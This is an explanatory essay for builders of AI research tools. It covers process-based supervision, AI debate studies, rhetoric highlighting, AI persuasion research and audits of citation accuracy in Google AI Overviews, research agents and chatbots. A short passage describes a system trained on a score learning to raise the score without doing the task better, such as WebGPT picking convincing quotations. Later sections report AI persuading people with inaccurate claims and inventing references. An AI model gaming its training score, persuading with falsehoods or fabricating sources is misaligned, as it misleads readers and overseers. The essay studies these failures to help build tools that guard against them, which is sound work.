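An answer can cite its sources correctly and still draw a conclusion that doesn't follow. Suppose the tool in the low-traffic example writes:

> Injuries in the zone fell from 120 to 90 [A]. Injuries on boundary roads did not rise [B]. The zone therefore prevented 30 injuries.

The conclusion assumes that injuries would have stayed at 120 without the zone, which the answer never states. Checking the citations would not reveal this gap, whether a verifier or a reader did it, because both cited sentences match their sources. To expose such gaps, builders can split the work into small steps, have a second model critique the argument, or mark doubtful sentences in the text.

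### Splitting the work into steps

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a nonprofit machine-learning lab, argues for building AI systems from small steps. In what they call an outcome-based system, developers train the whole system to produce results that score well, regardless of how it reaches them. In a process-based system, developers divide the task into steps that a person can understand and train or check each one separately. WebGPT falls between the two, because it had separate steps but learned its search strategy from ratings of its final answers.

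Their example is a person deciding whether to take iron supplements, who might proceed as follows:

1. Clarify the question, including the kind of iron, the benefit hoped for and what would settle the decision.
2. Search for candidate papers.
3. Ask of each study whether it addresses the question in similar people, whether it is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and whether its risk of bias is acceptable.
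4. Discard every study that fails any of these tests.
5. Summarise the studies that remain.
6. If none remain, relax the question and search again.

Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that this is "far from a great process", but it at least lets readers see where they disagree with it. In the low-traffic case, the third step would rule out the council report as evidence about causes, because the report doesn't compare the zone with anything else.

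They give two reasons for working this way. First, nobody will know for decades whether a long-range forecast or policy was right, so developers can't train a system on such outcomes. Second, a system trained on a score may learn to raise the score without doing the task better. WebGPT's tendency to pick convincing quotations, which Nakano and colleagues warned about, is a mild example of this.

In comments on the essay, one reader expected companies to face strong pressure to train all the steps together for better results. Stuhlmüller and Byun had conceded that such training tends to perform best on any single measure, and that the steps then soon lose their separate meanings. Another reader doubted that a very complex process is easier to understand than a trained model whose goal is known.

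Ought built a research assistant, Elicit, on these principles. By April 2022, it could search for, summarise and classify papers in one literature-review workflow, and about 1,500 people used it each month. Elicit shows its results in a table, with a row for each study and a column for each question, such as the sample size or the main finding. It supports the entries with quotations from the paper. A reader can check one entry at a time, which is much easier than checking a paragraph that combines twenty studies.

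But the table can't show which studies the filter wrongly removed. Suppose a model answers each of the three screening questions correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. A suitable study then passes all three only 86% of the time (0.95³), so the filter removes about one suitable study in seven. A tool should therefore also list the studies it removed and the reason for each.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

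Ought (2020) had already tested, without AI, whether people can judge an argument when each of them sees only a small part of it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a case for the claim, whether or not it was true, from subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against the claim.

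The judges had not read the review. Each saw a single step, such as one subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if all its steps passed.

Ought analysed 49 of these arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the best settings for combining the judgements, the procedure passed 10 of the true claims and one of the false ones, but Ought chose those settings after seeing the results. With the settings it used to study the errors, 12 true claims and 9 false ones passed, which is not much better than guessing. Judges also disagreed widely when assessing the same step.

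Nine arguments for false claims passed, and in eight of them the judges hadn't noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing. One of these claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The second expert couldn't point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals and no quotation showed the gap.

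The low-traffic conclusion has the same fault. Splitting the argument isolates the step from "injuries fell" to "the zone prevented injuries", but someone still has to notice what it lacks. Ought proposed making each step simpler and letting rebutters explain their objections as well as quote.

### Whether hard problems can be split

Critics object that hard problems don't split well. Companies have strong reasons to divide mental work into small independent tasks, yet engineers on a project constantly have to explain things to one another, because the best fix for a fault in one part may be a change to another. Ought ran a relay in which each person worked on a programming puzzle for a few minutes and left notes for the next. One participant said that the notes were mostly useless and that somebody eventually ignored them and solved the whole puzzle alone.

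Defenders reply that a few minutes is very little time, and that Ought may have picked hard cases to find where the method fails. They also expect AI models to cooperate better than employees do, because copies of one model have no rival interests and developers who work out a good division of labour can give it to every copy without extra work. Critics answer that coordination fails even among people who all want to help, and that a persuasive mistake can pass from one worker to the next as easily as a correct result.

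The objection seems strongest for original research, where nobody knows in advance what the parts of the work are. It is weaker for literature reviews, which people have long divided into searching, screening and extracting data. But the last step of a review is to weigh studies that disagree, and a table of studies doesn't divide that step into smaller ones.

### Critics and debates

An AI critic is a model that looks for faults in another model's argument. Given the low-traffic answer, it might write, "Injuries may have fallen across the whole town, so compare the zone with other streets." Ought's rebutters could not have made that objection under their rules. The reader still has to judge the criticism, which may be wrong or trivial.

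In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and respond to each other over several rounds, and a person who knows less than they do picks the winner. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

Experiments usually compare debate with a single adviser who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had human debaters, many from New York University's debate team, argue about questions on science-fiction stories. The judges could not read the stories, but the debaters could show them short quotations. Judges chose correctly 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after talking to one adviser, and the debates were about a third shorter than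 the conversations with an adviser. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage.

The next year, a study with better AI debaters did find that debate helped. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of question with GPT-4 Turbo as the debater. Software marked each quotation that matched the story exactly, and the researchers told judges to trust only those. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with one adviser and 88% with a debate. Letting judges ask the debaters questions made little difference, according to the survey *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024).

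In both experiments, the hidden story contained the answer and the judges had no opinion beforehand. Later experiments used questions about the real world. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after a session with GPT-4o, which could cite reference sources and acted either as debaters or as a single adviser. Debate raised their accuracy from 63% to 70%, while a single adviser left it at about 60%.

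Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false general belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three turns of up to 100 words each. There was no hidden text that settled the question.

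The table shows how often human judges were right in each experiment, with their accuracy beforehand where the researchers measured it in the same people.

| Experiment | Who argued | After one adviser | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 60% (61% before) | 70% (63% before) |
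| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% (51% before) | 58% (41% before) |

Debate leads by nine or ten points every time, but the newest result, from Carro and colleagues, is weaker than it looks. Their debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing, so its accuracy would have risen to that level even if the debates had only made everyone guess. The percentages imply about 92 judges in that group and 80 in the adviser group, and with so few people, the final nine-point gap could be random variation.

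Their other results suggest ways to use a debate. Judges who were at least 85% confident afterwards were right 75% of the time, though they made up only 28% of the sample. Combining several judges' votes after a debate raised accuracy from 43% to 63%, but letting judges discuss the debate before voting added nothing. AI judges responded less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. So a builder who tests a debate feature on AI judges can't assume that people will respond the same way.

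### When a debate beats a single answer

An adviser who is wrong half the time is a much worse guide than most AI tools. Rahman and colleagues report their results separately for right and wrong advisers, which makes it possible to estimate what a better adviser would have achieved. Judges ended up right in 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and in 37% when it was wrong. If *q* is the share of questions on which the adviser argues for the right answer, then

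judges' accuracy = 0.84*q* + 0.37(1 − *q*).

This reaches debate's 70% when *q* is about 0.7. On these figures, a debate helps readers more than a single adviser only if the adviser would be wrong on more than about 30% of the questions. The estimate assumes that judges would treat a more reliable adviser the same way. They would probably trust it more, which would lower the threshold. So debate suits hard or disputed questions better than routine ones.

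Debates also take time. A session took about 11 minutes, and the debates raised accuracy by 7 points. By the earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile, a debate is worth running only if a wrong answer would waste more than about two and a half hours of the reader's time. In a quicker version, one model writes the case for and against a claim in a single explanation, but without rebuttals.

### Marking weak reasoning in a text

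Most of what people read has no opponent attached. Forethought proposes "rhetoric highlighting", in which software underlines doubtful sentences on any page and explains each mark in a line. It would look for loaded wording, hidden assumptions, selective quotation, misused statistics and citations that misrepresent their source. In the low-traffic answer it might underline "therefore", with the note "assumes injuries would not have fallen anyway". The software would work in five steps:

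1. Split the text into claims, including those it only implies.
2. Fetch the relevant passages from cited works, along with other background.
3. Run classifiers trained to detect each kind of problem.
4. Estimate how serious each possible problem is.
5. Choose which marks to show, favouring serious and clear ones and avoiding repetition.

Forethought estimates the cost of marking text for someone who reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences on each page. If every sentence needs five model calls of 1,000 tokens each, an hour's reading takes 3 million tokens. At December 2025 prices, that would cost at least $1 and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars. Sharing the marks between readers removes most of the cost to each reader. At $10 per million tokens, marking one page costs $1, which is a hundredth of a cent per reader if 10,000 people read it.

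Forethought says that early versions of the assessment exist, but nobody has yet built them into a seamless reading tool. It suggests starting with narrower products, such as a plug-in that warns writers about ambiguous phrasing, or a button that checks whether a paper says what a text claims it says and shows the two side by side.

The button is the safer choice, because it works as a verifier and builders can measure its errors. False marks would be a bigger problem for a tool that checks every sentence. If 5% of sentences are misleading and that tool is as accurate as the invented verifier from earlier, the reader would see 81 marks in an hour, 57 of them false.

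Weak inferences and loaded wording are also harder to define than bad citations. Ought's judges often disagreed about whether a step followed, so a developer who trains a classifier on such judgements will have inconsistent labels. Residents may also disagree about which wording is loaded, with opponents of the scheme objecting to "low-traffic zone" and supporters to "road closures". Forethought proposes letting readers hide whole categories of marks, which would help them ignore the ones they distrust. Writers may get more use from the tool than readers, since they can fix a sentence or dismiss the mark before anyone else sees it.

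### When the better arguer is wrong

Each of these tools can also make a false conclusion more convincing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI persuades people in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

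AI seems to persuade better than people because it says more. When the researchers limited it to human speed and replies of about 55 words, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the experiments, conversations with more claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. People could barely tell when claims were false, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

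AI can also change behaviour. In another experiment, it raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. But five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes of opinion about policies, which needn't be mistakes, and each person heard only one persuader. Rahman and colleagues tested factual judgements, with either a single adviser or a debate. When a single adviser was wrong and contradicted a judge who had been right, the judge switched to the wrong answer in 51% of sessions. Across all single-adviser sessions, 27% to 41% of judges who started out right ended up wrong, depending on how confident they had been. With a debate, the range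 was 12% to 20%, so an opponent prevents many of these errors but not all.

An opponent helps most when it can show the judge evidence that settles the question, as the debaters could by quoting the hidden stories. Khan and colleagues also found that as they selected more persuasive arguments, AI judges became more accurate after debates but less accurate after hearing a single adviser. They did not repeat this comparison with human judges. Carro and colleagues cite later work in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

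A reply can't help if the honest side fails to make the decisive point. This happened in 46% of the wrong judgements after Michael and colleagues' human debates. In 33%, the judge stopped too early, sometimes straight after changing sides, so the debaters couldn't answer the judge's final reasoning. Two copies of one model that read the same search results are also likely to miss the same things. If neither has found the study showing that injuries also fell in neighbouring towns, they may argue at length about the council report without mentioning this. A debate also can't produce the right answer if both sides defend wrong ones. For example, one side might credit the low-traffic zone and the other a new bypass, when the real cause was a fall in traffic across the region.

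The reply should also get as much space as the argument it answers. Khan and colleagues gave both debaters the same word limit. If a tool argues at length for its answer and then adds a two-line "counterpoint", one side gets the same advantage in length that AI had over the human debaters.

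## How often citations hold up in working systems

An audit measures how often a finished tool's citations fail. The auditor should:

1. Collect questions that real users ask and put them to the tool with its ordinary settings, saving each cited page at the same time because pages change.
2. Draw citations at random from the answers.
3. Check that each link opens.
4. Check that the page is about the subject of the statement.
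5. Check that the page supports the statement.
6. If a verifier makes these judgements, have people recheck a sample of them, including some acceptances.
7. Report the failure rate with an interval.

Suppose 22 of 200 citations fail. The failure rate is 11%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 16%. For a rate *p* in a sample of *n*, the Wilson method, which copes well with small rates, gives the limits as

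(*p* + *z*² / 2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n* + *z*² / 4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*² / *n*), with *z* = 1.96.

The formula treats the 200 citations as independent, but citations in the same answer tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation within an answer is 0.1, ten citations from each of 20 answers give as much information as 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 105, independent citations. The interval then widens to about 6–18%, so it's better to take one citation from each of 200 answers.

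A verifier's mistakes also distort the result. If it catches a share *d* of the failures and wrongly flags a share *w* of the good citations, then

true failure rate = (share flagged − *w*) / (*d* − *w*).

The hypothetical verifier from earlier (*d* = 80%, *w* = 10%) would flag 17.7% of citations when 11% fail. An auditor who counted every flag as a failure would overstate the failure rate by more than half. A sample of citations also leaves out statements without citations, so the auditor should sample statements too.

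### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the summaries Google shows above its search results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, 7,583 of which returned an overview. A model split the overviews into claims and compared each claim with the text of all the pages its overview cited.

Of the 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked support. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages conflicted with one another on 1.4%. One overview said that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, a site that none of its sources mentioned. Another said that Artemis II orbits the Moon, but according to a cited page, the mission would only loop around it.

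The researchers say the rate of unsupported claims could be as low as 5.3%, because their software didn't read pages on social and video sites such as Facebook and YouTube, which received 14% of the citations. More than half of the claims counted as unsupported came from overviews that cited at least one such page. The 5.3% figure assumes that the unread pages support all of those claims.

That assumption is too generous even by the audit's own definitions. About 1,400 of those claims contradicted a page that the software had read. Even if an unread page supported them, the sources would disagree, and such cases still count as failures. Counting these claims as failures gives about 6.7%.

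Some of the other failures occurred because the cited page had changed by the time the audit software read it. This happened often with overviews about the weather, which use live figures. In the climate category, which is mostly weather searches, only 48% of claims had support, compared with 95% in health.

Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and overturned two. They upheld all 60 rejections in the sample, which is good evidence that the failures the model found are real. The recheck is weaker evidence about failures the model missed, because it covered only 20 of the 82,933 claims the model judged clearly supported, and one of those 20 verdicts was wrong.

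Oumi, a company that makes verifiers, audited the same product at the request of *The New York Times* and found that 33% of 4,876 claims lacked support, three times the earlier rate (Webb, 2026, *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*). The audit used SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions from OpenAI. About 91% of the overviews answered the question correctly, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. Oumi compared claims only with the extracts that Google's links point to, so a claim supported elsewhere on the page could count as a failure.

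*How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a *New York Times* article syndicated in the *Miami Herald*, describes one error, in which an overview said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987. The museum opened in May 1986. The overview cited a Facebook page that gave no date, a travel blog that was inexact, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. Google objected that the SimpleQA benchmark contains mistakes and doesn't reflect what people search for. Webb replies that Gemini models score about the same on a corrected version, which answers only the first objection.

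Oumi also compared answers to 158 questions before and after Google moved the overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, but the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%.

### Research agents

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as deep research agents on 130 questions. Software extracted the citations from each report and fetched the pages. A model then judged whether each page was relevant and whether it supported the statement that cited it. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 94% of links worked and over 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% passed the support check. The table shows a selection of the results.

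| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| OSS-120B (open) | 84% | 69% | 24% |

GPT-5.4 had the most reliable links of the models in the table but failed the support check more than half the time. An auditor who checks only links and topics will therefore miss most of the failures.

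The support check is strict in ways that probably lower the scores. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the software applies it to all the uncited sentences before it, although it may belong only to the last one. The judge also checks each page separately, so it can reject correct citations when a statement needs two pages for full support. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by checking all the cited pages together. Onweller and colleagues adjusted their judge after people reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions, but they don't report how often people agreed with it.

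### What more searching does

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, an agent could make. The table shows the share of citations that passed the support check.

| Maximum tool calls | 2 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 46% | 43% | 38% | 36% | 37% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 74% | 69% | 61% | 62% | 59% | 58% |

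The paper summarises this as an average drop of about 42 percentage points (which it writes as 42%) across the two models. GPT-5.4 lost 62 points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 22, so the average describes neither of them well. The results have no margins of error. A report written after two tool calls presumably contains few citations, so the starting figures would be the least certain. At every depth, over 92% of links worked and over 92% of pages were relevant.

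The researchers attribute this to information overload. A model that has read more pages has more facts to keep apart, so it is more likely to credit a fact to the wrong page. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, and other explanations fit the results. An agent may write only a few simple claims after two searches, but after 150 it can attempt comparisons and totals that no single page contains. A judge that reads pages separately will reject those even when they are right. Agents that search a lot may also have to shorten what they have read, and can lose track of which page a fact came from.

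A builder could test the overload explanation by giving a model the same ten useful pages each time and increasing the number of irrelevant ones. If support falls as the number of irrelevant pages grows, overload is the likely cause.

Onweller and colleagues measured whether citations held up, not whether the agent had found the important evidence, so their results don't show that agents should stop after two searches. A short search can easily miss a decisive study. It is safer to search widely and then write each part of the report from only the few passages that bear on it.

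### Which part of the agent makes the mistake

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* traces failed citations back through three open-source research systems on 20 tasks. In these systems, searchers extract or summarise web pages, researchers write notes from what the searchers found, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. In MS-Agent, a separate reporter drafts the chapters.

The method starts with a sentence in the report that its citations don't support. A model checks whether the sentence follows from the material the orchestrator received, and whether the orchestrator kept the necessary citations. If so, the model checks the part of the system that wrote that material, and keeps working backward until it finds a mistake or reaches an original page.

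| System | Citation recall of its reports | Errors that began with the orchestrator | Errors that were invented content |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 59% | 85% | 31% |
| MS-Agent | 29% | 53% | 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7% | 100% | 95% |

Most errors in AI-Q and MS-Agent were citation faults, such as a missing or incomplete citation for something the agent had in its material. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the numbers of internal notes instead of web pages. A reader can't check such a sentence, but it may well be true. TrajectoryKit ran on a much smaller model, and its orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a source that didn't contain it.

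The parts of these systems that handled one document at a time were the most reliable. In AI-Q, 4% of the extracts from single pages had faults, compared with 62% of the sampled sentences in summaries that combined several pages. This fits the idea that models make errors when they merge sources. But the systems also use weaker models for some parts, so the number of documents isn't the only difference.

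Two small changes to AI-Q seemed to help. Giving the orchestrator the original extracts instead of the researchers' notes raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 88% to 94%. Telling it not to use uncited information raised recall by about the same amount. The standard errors for recall were three to four points, so chance could explain the recall gains. The shares in the table are also approximate, because the judge matched human labels for only 76% of 50 sentences.

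### Links that never existed

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked whether dead links had ever worked by looking them up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted a link with an archived copy as stale and one without a copy as invented, so a link to a real page that nobody archived would count as invented.

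Across ten models from 2025 and earlier, 5% to 18% of links didn't open, and 3% to 13% had probably never existed. The two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links overall, compared with 4.8% for the eight ordinary models with search. Google's agent cited 113 links per question and invented 13.3% of them, while OpenAI's cited 41 and invented 3.5%. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, though they couldn't inspect either system.

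Builders can work out what to fix by checking whether a tool's dead links are stale or invented. A tool with many stale links needs a fresher search index, while one with many invented links is writing addresses that its search never returned. All the dead links from four of OpenAI's search models were invented.

Rao and colleagues also built a link checker that models can use while they write. On 435 expert questions, it cut the share of dead links from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, used the checker but kept proposing links that the checker had flagged, and 7.5% of its links were still dead. Paywalls and blocks on automated visitors left another 10% to 20% of links unclassified, though most of those the researchers sampled were live. Such a checker is inexpensive and worth having,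 but it can't determine whether a working page supports the statement that cites it.

### Invented references in professional and academic work

A reference without a link is easier to invent and slower to check. Rao and colleagues recount that in 2023 a court penalised a New York lawyer whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI...* (Hale, 2026) described a publication by KPMG, one of the world's largest accounting firms, that was full of hallucinations. GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI text, warned at the time that invented citations were becoming more common.

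*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* checked 2,736 references that the chatbot gave in 350 answers about 70 recommendations in orthopaedics. Of these references, 7% did not exist, and only 49% were correct in every detail. The most common error, in 37% of references, was a wrong PubMed number, the identifier that many readers would use to look up the article. Only 8% of the answers had entirely correct references.

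AI search tools may be more likely to invent references when asked for longer lists. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, none of the tools invented a reference when asked for up to ten articles on topics in cardiology. When the researchers asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references (17%), all after the eleventh item and nine on one emerging topic. A model may start inventing references when it runs out of real articles, so a tool should be able to return a shorter list than the user requested.

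*Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* found that every chatbot it tested invented references, except OpenEvidence, a service for doctors. It suggests that OpenEvidence may take its references from a search of medical literature instead of having the model write them. Builders can do the same by letting the model choose only from search results and having software print the reference.

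### Earlier audits of news and medical answers

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025 by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism in Columbia Journalism Review, tested eight AI search tools. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an extract from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. An ordinary Google search for each extract returned the original article among the first three results. The tools often guessed instead of declining to answer, invented links, or cited copies of an article on other sites. Licensing deals with publishers did not guarantee accurate citation. The test measures whether a tool can identify a text's source, which is a different task from citing support for its own statements.

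The European Broadcasting Union and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a much larger test by 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and journalists rated 2,709 answers. They found a significant problem in 45% of answers and a significant problem with sources in 31%. In one answer about Elon Musk, Gemini credited a satirical Radio France item but linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information.

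Gemini accounts for much of the 31%. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 18%.

The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), treats all 45% as misrepresentation. But that figure includes answers whose only serious fault was a missing source, and 20% of all answers had major accuracy problems. The assistants had also been improving. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between two rounds of the BBC's own tests. The 45% and 31% figures describe products from mid-2025, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still used them more than a year after the broadcasters collected the answers.

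The best-known medical audit is SourceCheckup, an automatic system that writes medical questions and checks the sources cited in the answers. In the 2024 version, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, the system's judgements matched the consensus of three physicians 88% of the time. Models without web access gave working links only 40% to 70% of the time. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 800 questions and found that 50% to 90% of answers, depending on the model, were not fully supported by their cited sources. GPT-4o with web search was among the better models, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported.

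### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The audits measured different things, so we can't conclude from these figures that Google's overviews are more reliable than medical chatbots.

| Audit | Unit | Questions | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Claim | Trending searches | The cited pages together don't support it | 11% |
| Webb | Claim | Hard factual questions | The linked extracts don't support it | 33% |
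| Onweller and colleagues | Statement and one citation | Research tasks | That page doesn't support it | 23–61% (eleven leading models) |
| EBU and BBC | Answer | News | A journalist finds a significant sourcing problem | 31% |
| Wu and colleagues | Answer | Medicine | At least one statement lacks full support | 50–90% |
| Rao and colleagues | Link | Research tasks | It doesn't open | 5–18% |

The failure rate can differ several-fold depending on whether it is counted per claim or per overview. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, 11% of claims lacked support, but 58% of overviews contained at least one such claim, because an overview had 13 claims on average. The two audits of AI Overviews nearly agree when counted per overview. Xu and colleagues found 42% fully supported, and Oumi found 39% fully supported and correct. Oumi's failure rate per claim was much higher, but its rate per overview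 was similar because its overviews had only about three claims each.

The choice of questions matters just as much. The broadcasters' journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Both sets of answers came from the same four assistants in the same weeks.

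All the audits also omit the reliability of the cited source, so an answer could pass every check in the table by accurately citing a bad study. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that no current benchmark follows a claim through its citation and the supporting passage to the reliability of the source.

Someone choosing between two tools therefore has to give both the same questions, judge them by the same standard, and check a large sample of citations. If one tool's citations fail 11% of the time and the other's 7%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 800 independent citations from each.

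## How many readers open the sources, and what citations do to trust

A bad citation does less harm if the reader opens the link and notices the problem. Audits can't show how often that happens, because auditors open every link they sample. Records of ordinary browsing suggest that readers open very few links.

### Clicks on cited sources

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) followed a panel of 900 US adults throughout March 2025. Software on the panelists' devices logged every page visit, including 91,121 visits to Google search pages. In April, the researchers collected those search pages again, noted which had an AI Overview, and saved up to three of the sources each overview cited. They counted a click on a cited source when the next page a panelist visited matched one of the saved sources.

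About 18% of searches produced an overview, and people clicked a cited source on only about 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of pages with an overview and 15% of pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with an overview and 16% of pages without one. These gaps remained after the researchers adjusted for the wording and length of the query and for differences between panelists. But overviews appear more often for questions, many of which need only a short answer, so we can't conclude from this study that the overviews caused the gaps.

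The 1% figure is approximate. It leaves out clicks on a fourth or later source, and visits to a source after some other page. Some overviews may also have changed between March and April, so that a real click no longer matched. The figure could also be too high in some cases, because a person who reached a cited page through the ordinary results would count as having clicked a cited source. Still, these errors would have to be very large for the true figure to show that readers regularly check sources.

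The study also can't show what people read without clicking. Someone who sees that an overview about a drug cites a national health service has learned something about the answer, but the log doesn't record this. On a phone, however, the overview may not display any sources until the reader taps "Show more".

People also rarely visit other websites from ChatGPT. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) used browsing records from US desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. Users visited at least one outside website after 5.4% of 409,133 ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Of the households that used ChatGPT, 74.4% never followed a link from it in the ten months.

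ChatGPT answers many requests without searching the web, so some of these sessions had no source to open, and the 5.4% understates how often people open a source when they have one. But it may overstate how often they check the evidence, because they may follow a link to use a tool or buy something. The rate was highest, at about 13%, when people were also browsing technical or academic sites. It was among the lowest when they were browsing reference sites, where one might have expected more checking.

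People look at source details much more often than they open the source. In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) asked 372 people to write a short argumentative essay with help from an AI that cited web pages. Each of four groups saw the AI's sources displayed in a different way, and every essay had to cite at least four sources. In all four groups, participants hovered over citations far more often than they clicked them, and they clicked less than once per exchange with the AI. Some of the hovering was probably accidental, especially where the source details were always on the screen.

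Even people who had to cite sources opened few of them. The AI showed each participant about 26 citations on average. The average participant opened between one and five sources, depending on the layout, and spent 23 to 69 seconds reading them. The average essay contained more than five citations, so in every group the average writer cited more often than they opened a source.

People report more checking than the click data suggest. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US chatbot users. About 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time, though only 14 people said they always did. This is compatible with the click data, because a person who checks one answer in fifty verifies "some of the time", and the most common methods included looking for more information online, which wouldn't register as a click on a cited source. One interviewee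 said they would click a source, but probably not when in a hurry.

Skipping the check is often sensible when little depends on the answer. Neither browsing study recorded how much depended on the answers, so we can't tell how many of the skipped checks would have been worth making. But if readers rarely open the sources, most of a citation's effect must come from readers seeing that it is there.

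### Relevant and random citations

In March 2024, Ding, Facciani and colleagues tested how citations affect trust (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 2025). Each of the 303 participants asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five, as bracketed numbers that showed a web address on hover. About half of the participants with citations got links from a Google search based on the answer, and the others got links that belonged to earlier participants' questions.

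Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations was too small to distinguish from chance.

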